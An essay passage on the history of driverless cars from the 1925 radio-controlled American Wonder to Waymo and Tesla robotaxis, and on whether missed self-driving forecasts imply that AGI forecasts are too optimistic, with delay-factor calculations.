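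Tesla also reports that its service caused no injuries between 22 January and 18 October (财闻's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026)). This is almost no evidence about deaths, since by Kalra and Paddock's formula human drivers would cover 10 million miles without a death about 90% of the time. It is better evidence about injuries, because American roads normally have roughly one injury crash for every two million miles driven, or about five per 10 million. But Tesla did the counting, and a count of injuries its service "caused" leaves out crashes that Tesla blames on others.

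China has similar services. Baidu, the search company, reported about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, similar to Waymo's total at the time. Its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide each had roughly a thousand robotaxis by the start of 2026, and some of WeRide's were in the Middle East.

### What the people outside the car do

All these services have staff watching from a distance. Waymo's staff provide remote assistance, which means they answer questions from the car's software or advise it while the car keeps driving, so critics who conclude that the cars are remote-controlled are mostly wrong about Waymo. For example, if the software cannot determine whether a row of cones closes a lane, it sends pictures and a question to a person, who picks an answer or suggests a path. The software still steers and brakes, and it can reject the suggestion.

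Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 people were on duty at any time to answer requests from some 3,000 cars. The American Wonder needed its operator for every second of its run, whereas a Waymo car that gets no answer can still detect the road and stop. Stopping is safe for the car but can hold up other road users. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many Waymo cars requested confirmation at dark traffic lights that the answers came late, and cars blocked junctions.

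Tesla's practice is closer to the radio control of 1925. When a Cybercab gets stuck, an employee connects to it and drives it out remotely, which Musk compared to driving a radio-controlled car, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克坦言无人驾驶出租车难题* (2026). He added that giving everyone on the internet the same access would be dangerous. This is one reason private sales have started slowly, since the car has no steering wheel an owner could use to free it, and Tesla has not finished the software that would let owners do so another way.

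### Manhattan

Nobody can yet hail a driverless car on the New York streets where Houdina's car ran. Testing self-driving cars there requires approval from both the city and the state, as Khalifeh (2026) explains in *Are Tesla’s Cybercabs racing past NYC regulators?*. Only Waymo has obtained the city's permit, which required it to keep a driver behind the wheel at all times. Waymo drove thousands of miles under the permit, filed ten reports and met city officials more than twenty times.

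The obstacle to Waymo in New York is now political. Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew her support for a bill that would have let the company open in the state outside New York City. In the city, the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions oppose the service, according to Popa (2026), in *New York City has defeated Waymo*. In September, a new Waymo-backed group that includes former officials began lobbying for a change (Jefferson (2026), in *Waymo-Backed Group Wrangles Big Names to Sell Albany on Self-Driving Cars*).

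Tesla needs no permit to test its cars on the same streets in Manhattan, because New York City does not count a system as autonomous if a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. City officials learned of the cars by spotting them. Tesla's Cybercabs in Austin have no steering wheel, but the ones it is testing in Manhattan have one, with a person sitting behind it.

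## How the 1925 car is used to judge forecasts about AI

The American Wonder enters arguments about technology mostly through popular histories. *The Surprisingly Long History of Driverless Cars* (Roos, 2026), published on History.com in March, makes it the first landmark, ahead of RCA's road test in Nebraska. Roos writes that radio controlled every part of the car, yet treats it as the start of a century of work on self-driving. Mental Floss' *7 Early Attempts at Self-Driving Cars* also puts it first, under a heading that calls it radio-controlled. Discover calls 1925 the unofficial start of the driverless era and explains that a crew controlled the American Wonder from a second car.

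All three mention the remote control. But most later entries in such lists are machines that steered themselves, by following a wire or using cameras, so the 1925 car, listed first, looks like a poor early version of them.

Writers have drawn opposite lessons from the 1925 car. Discover's article, published when General Motors was planning to launch self-driving cars in big cities by 2019, presented the 1925 run as the start of a long effort that was nearly complete. Roos quotes Anthony Townsend, a researcher at Cornell Tech, who sees the failure on Fifth Avenue as the start of a pattern that continues in today's malfunctions. The comparison is loose, because in 1925 a person was making the decisions and the steering gear slipped. When a robotaxi stops at a dark traffic light and waits for advice, the problem is in its decision-making, and only that kind of failure has much to do with AI.

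### "Twenty years away"

Some accounts of this history repeat the remark that self-driving cars have been 20 years away for almost a century. At least one writer who repeats it cites Wetmore's *Driving the Dream* (2003), a history of automated highways. Its subtitle refers to 60 years, which goes back to about the time of Futurama. Measured from then, the wait is now a little over 80 years. It is a century only if measured from the radio-controlled cars.

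*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) collects and grades 31 dated predictions, which can be used to check the "20 years" remark. Five were made between 1940 and 1973. Four of these were for 20 years ahead and the other for 15, so the remark is about right for that period. The remaining 26 were made from 2010 onward. Their median lead is between three and four years, and only two have a lead of 15 years or more.

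Human Transit's *The Old, Old Idea of High-Tech Cars* (2023) reports the historian Peter Norton's finding that enthusiasm for high-tech cars peaks every 25 to 30 years, in the 1930s, the 1960s, the 1990s and again recently. In this pattern, people made promises in bursts and then mostly stopped, rather than continually pushing back the predicted date.

### The argument from late cars to late AI

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) opens with failed predictions about self-driving cars. The Guardian had predicted that its readers would be permanent back-seat drivers from 2020, and Business Insider had predicted 10 million self-driving cars by that year. Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, places these failures in a cycle of optimism and disappointment as old as AI research. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that within 20 years machines would be able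 to do any work a man can do. Funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, in what researchers call AI winters. In 1984 the computer scientist Drew McDermott had warned of a collapse if autonomous vehicles "fail to roll".

Mitchell's explanation is that people misjudge which tasks are hard. They see and walk without noticeable effort, so they assume these abilities are simple, although seeing and walking are harder to build into a machine than playing chess. They also take success at a narrow task for a first step towards general intelligence. She repeats the engineer Stuart Dreyfus's joke that this is like crediting the first monkey to climb a tree with progress towards the moon. The joke fits the American Wonder rather well, because better radio control would never have produced a car that could see.

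The predictions she opens with are still unfulfilled, since Waymo's fleet is in the thousands. But she does not mention that Waymo's public service in Phoenix was already several months old when she was writing in mid-2021. She also expected the cycle of AI booms and winters to continue, but five years later the next winter has not come.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubt that AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043, which they call transformative AGI (artificial general intelligence). To estimate the probability, they listed ten things that must all happen, gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied them.

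Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use self-driving to assess the first of the ten steps, inventing the necessary algorithms, which they give a 60% chance. Of the 31 self-driving predictions they graded, they rated 27 too optimistic and four unknown. They consider driving much easier than AGI, since rats and goldfish have learned a rudimentary version of it. They argue that AGI should take longer because companies have spent about $100 billion on driving without solving it. One reason they give for the difficulty is that a car company has to pay for a fleet to gather experience on real roads, whereas the game-playing program AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours.

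The paper's ten probabilities multiply to 0.4%, and the record of driverless cars has little effect on that result. Raising the chance that the algorithms arrive from 60% to 100% would lift the result only to about 0.7%. The second step, a way for AI to learn jobs faster than people do, got 40%, and making that certain as well gives about 1.7%. The result stays low in large part because the paper gives only a 16% chance that running costs fall below $25 an hour. Someone who rejects the analogy with cars could therefore still accept most of the paper's case.

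Events since 2023 have weakened the analogy. The essay rated Waymo's performance below human level after 14 years of work, and cited its $30 billion valuation as a sign that investors were losing faith. Two crash studies, though flawed, now favour Waymo over human drivers. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that by January the company was considering a share sale at about $100 billion. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did write in a footnote that they would not be surprised if self-driving succeeded commercially this decade.

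Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, explained in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel why a good demonstration can come long before a product. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and in his experience each further nine takes as much work as the one before. If a car needs five nines, its developers have therefore done a fifth of the work when it reaches the first nine and can give a decent demonstration.

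Karpathy thought Tesla had gained two or three nines of reliability in his five years there, or one every 1.7 to 2.5 years. At that pace, the four nines after a demonstration would take 7 to 10 years. He took a faultless ride in a Waymo car in about 2014, and Waymo opened its Phoenix service six years later. That is a little faster than his figures imply, but they are very rough and come from Tesla.

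He also doubted that robotaxis had got rid of the driver, saying "we've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them". If that were literally true, robotaxis would be driven by remote control, as the American Wonder was. But he added that he knew nothing specific about Waymo. The company has far too few remote assistants on duty to drive its cars.

Arvind Narayanan, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology* with Sayash Kapoor, argues in slides for a World Bank conference that adoption limits the speed of innovation, and gives self-driving as his example. In his view, AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. This is slow for cars because a company has to drive a great deal to encounter rare situations, but can't safely drive that much until its cars can handle them. He also points out that about 40% of American adults were using generative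 AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours.

The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the choice of reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the new one. It argues that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

### Do the missed dates carry over?

The makers of the American Wonder are not known to have predicted self-driving, so they did not miss a deadline for it. Sceptics can concede this with almost no damage to their argument. Mitchell begins with the 2020 deadlines, the table of 31 predictions begins in 1940, and Karpathy begins with a Carnegie Mellon truck from 1986, so none of these arguments relies on the 1925 car.

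A more serious problem is how people choose the predictions. Someone who sets out to show that forecasters are too optimistic will remember the failures. The table has no entries between 1973 and 2010, so it omits Congress's 1997 target for an automated road, which engineers met. Eight of the 31 entries are by Elon Musk, so they are closer to one test of a bad forecaster than to eight independent tests. The entry for Herbert Simon, dated 1965 with a lead of 20 years, may be a version of his prediction about all human work, which Mitchell quotes from 1960. If so, the table counts a failed forecast about AI as a forecast about cars.

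Brooks has a better answer to this objection than most. He regularly revisits a 2017 snapshot of 20 predictions by major executives, taken when nobody knew how they would turn out. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and he marks all eighteen as missed. His standard is strict, as he doesn't count a taxi service as driverless if its cars can call on remote staff, but most of the predictions would probably fail a looser standard too.

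The snapshot, however, records what executives said in public while they were selling cars and raising money. In *Self driving car bets* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes what people in the field told him in private. In early 2016 he began offering even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. About a dozen people took the bet, and he lost. Almost everyone he talked to had thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy. These were only the people he happened to meet, but if they were typical, experts did not share the optimism in the headlines.

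Looking back, he thought he should have said 30 to 40% instead of 60%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. He then gave roughly a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have the economic impact of cheap simulations of human experts. Unlike the car insiders, the AGI researchers he most respected tended to think his forecast was too low. If the lesson of the cars is to listen to the people doing the work, it therefore supports a more optimistic forecast for AI.

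After losing, Christiano made a new forecast in a comment under the post. His median estimate for service in ten of the 50 largest American cities was two and a half years, or about January 2026. Waymo was then in five cities. By September it was running without safety drivers in 14, so he missed by less than a year, unless several of those cities are too small to count.

That result also illustrates the simplest objection to the sceptics, which is that driverless cars did eventually arrive. Missed dates are poor evidence that a technology is impossible. Delays can still be costly for people who planned around the predicted date, as they were for the backers of Argo AI and Cruise. A government preparing for AI has good reason to care whether a forecast is off by two years or twenty.

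The hardest disagreement is over errors. Driving is mostly easy, but there are a few moments when a mistake kills someone. Christiano argues that most jobs are different, and that software engineers can write tests and check their work before it matters. In the interview with Patel, Karpathy responded to this line of argument by saying that quick amateur programs can tolerate mistakes, but a flaw in serious production code can expose the personal data of millions of people. He granted that software spreads far more easily than anything physical.

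Testing lets AI practice writing software easily, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought the car companies lacked that kind of practice, so AI should learn to write software faster than it learned to drive. Karpathy's argument about nines of reliability applies to the decision to run that software without a human check. It is a reason to expect people to be slow to hand over control, but a much weaker reason to expect AI to be slow to gain the ability.

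Whether late driverless cars imply late AGI also depends on how AGI is defined. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable work, which includes driving, so late driverless cars do mean late AGI in their sense. An AI that does only office work or research doesn't need to drive, and it could arrive before driverless cars if seeing and reacting are the hard part for machines, as Mitchell argues.

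Sceptics have also missed dates. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that Tesla was years away from any realistic deployment of a taxi without a steering wheel, and that he would not be surprised if it never happened. Tesla began paid rides in its Cybercab in Austin that September. In 2018 Brooks had predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like one, but he did not give it full credit because of its remote staff.

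He could say the same of the Cybercab, which needs remote staff too. Two developments that arrived earlier than one forecaster predicted don't show that AI in general is running ahead of expectations. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that forecast dates for AGI had moved earlier in surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, but that too few forecasts had been resolved to tell how reliable any of these methods is.

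### Calculating a delay

Some of this can be put in numbers. Take the years from a prediction to the arrival of the thing predicted, and divide by the years the forecaster allowed:

delay factor = (year of arrival − year of prediction) / (year due − year of prediction)

Futurama's 1939 forecast was for 1960, 21 years later. If arrival means Waymo's opening to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, the wait was 81 years, about 3.9 times as long as forecast. By the same measure, Sergey Brin's 2012 forecast of five years took eight, or 1.6 times as long. A sceptic who multiplies a ten-year AI forecast by these ratios gets 39 years using Futurama's and 16 using Brin's.

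Judgments of these forecasts depend heavily on what counts as the arrival of driverless cars. Roos dates the first self-driving taxi ride to 2015, when Google's Firefly prototype carried a passenger in Austin. The strictest standard is level 5, the engineers' term for a car that does all the driving in all conditions. Coding Horror's *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* records a $10,000 charity bet by the programmer John Carmack that such cars will be commercially available in major cities by 1 January 2030.

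| What counts as arrival | Year | Futurama (1939, for 1960) | Brin (2012, for 2017) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firefly carries a passenger on public roads | 2015 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Volunteers ride in Phoenix with staff at the wheel | 2017 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Anyone in Phoenix can ride with nobody at the wheel | 2020 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Waymo runs without safety drivers in ten cities | 2026 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Level 5 cars, if Carmack wins on the last day | 2030 | 4.3 | 3.6 |

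Futurama's factor hardly changes, because 15 years make little difference to a wait of about 80. Brin's changes from early to very late. For predictions with short leads, which include most of those made since 2010, the factor reflects the definition more than the forecaster. Two of Musk's entries in the table of 31 predictions have a lead of zero years, so their factor is undefined.

Even the steady figure for Futurama depends on what counts as arrival. General Motors had promised automatic spacing between cars, which is much less than a robotaxi, and the 1997 San Diego demonstration came close to delivering it. If that demonstration counts, the factor falls to 58 / 21, or 2.8.

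Mitchell quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, who predicted in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. If that means 2025, he allowed 17 years. Sarma and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, some leaders of AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. If it arrives in 2030, the wait will have been 22 years, or 1.3 times what Legg predicted. They also cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those dates would make the wait 2.3 and 6.4 times as long as he predicted.

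There has already been a dispute of this kind about AI agents. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) writes that he had just accepted 2025 as the year of agents when he heard Karpathy say that they would take a decade. Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern one could hire, while Willison was using a different definition.

Nobody can calculate a delay factor (the actual wait divided by the predicted wait) for 1925 unless someone finds a dated prediction of self-driving from that year. The American Wonder came 95 years before the Phoenix service, so a promise for 1935 would give a factor of 9.5 and a promise for 1975 would give 1.9. Houdina's company is not known to have made either promise.
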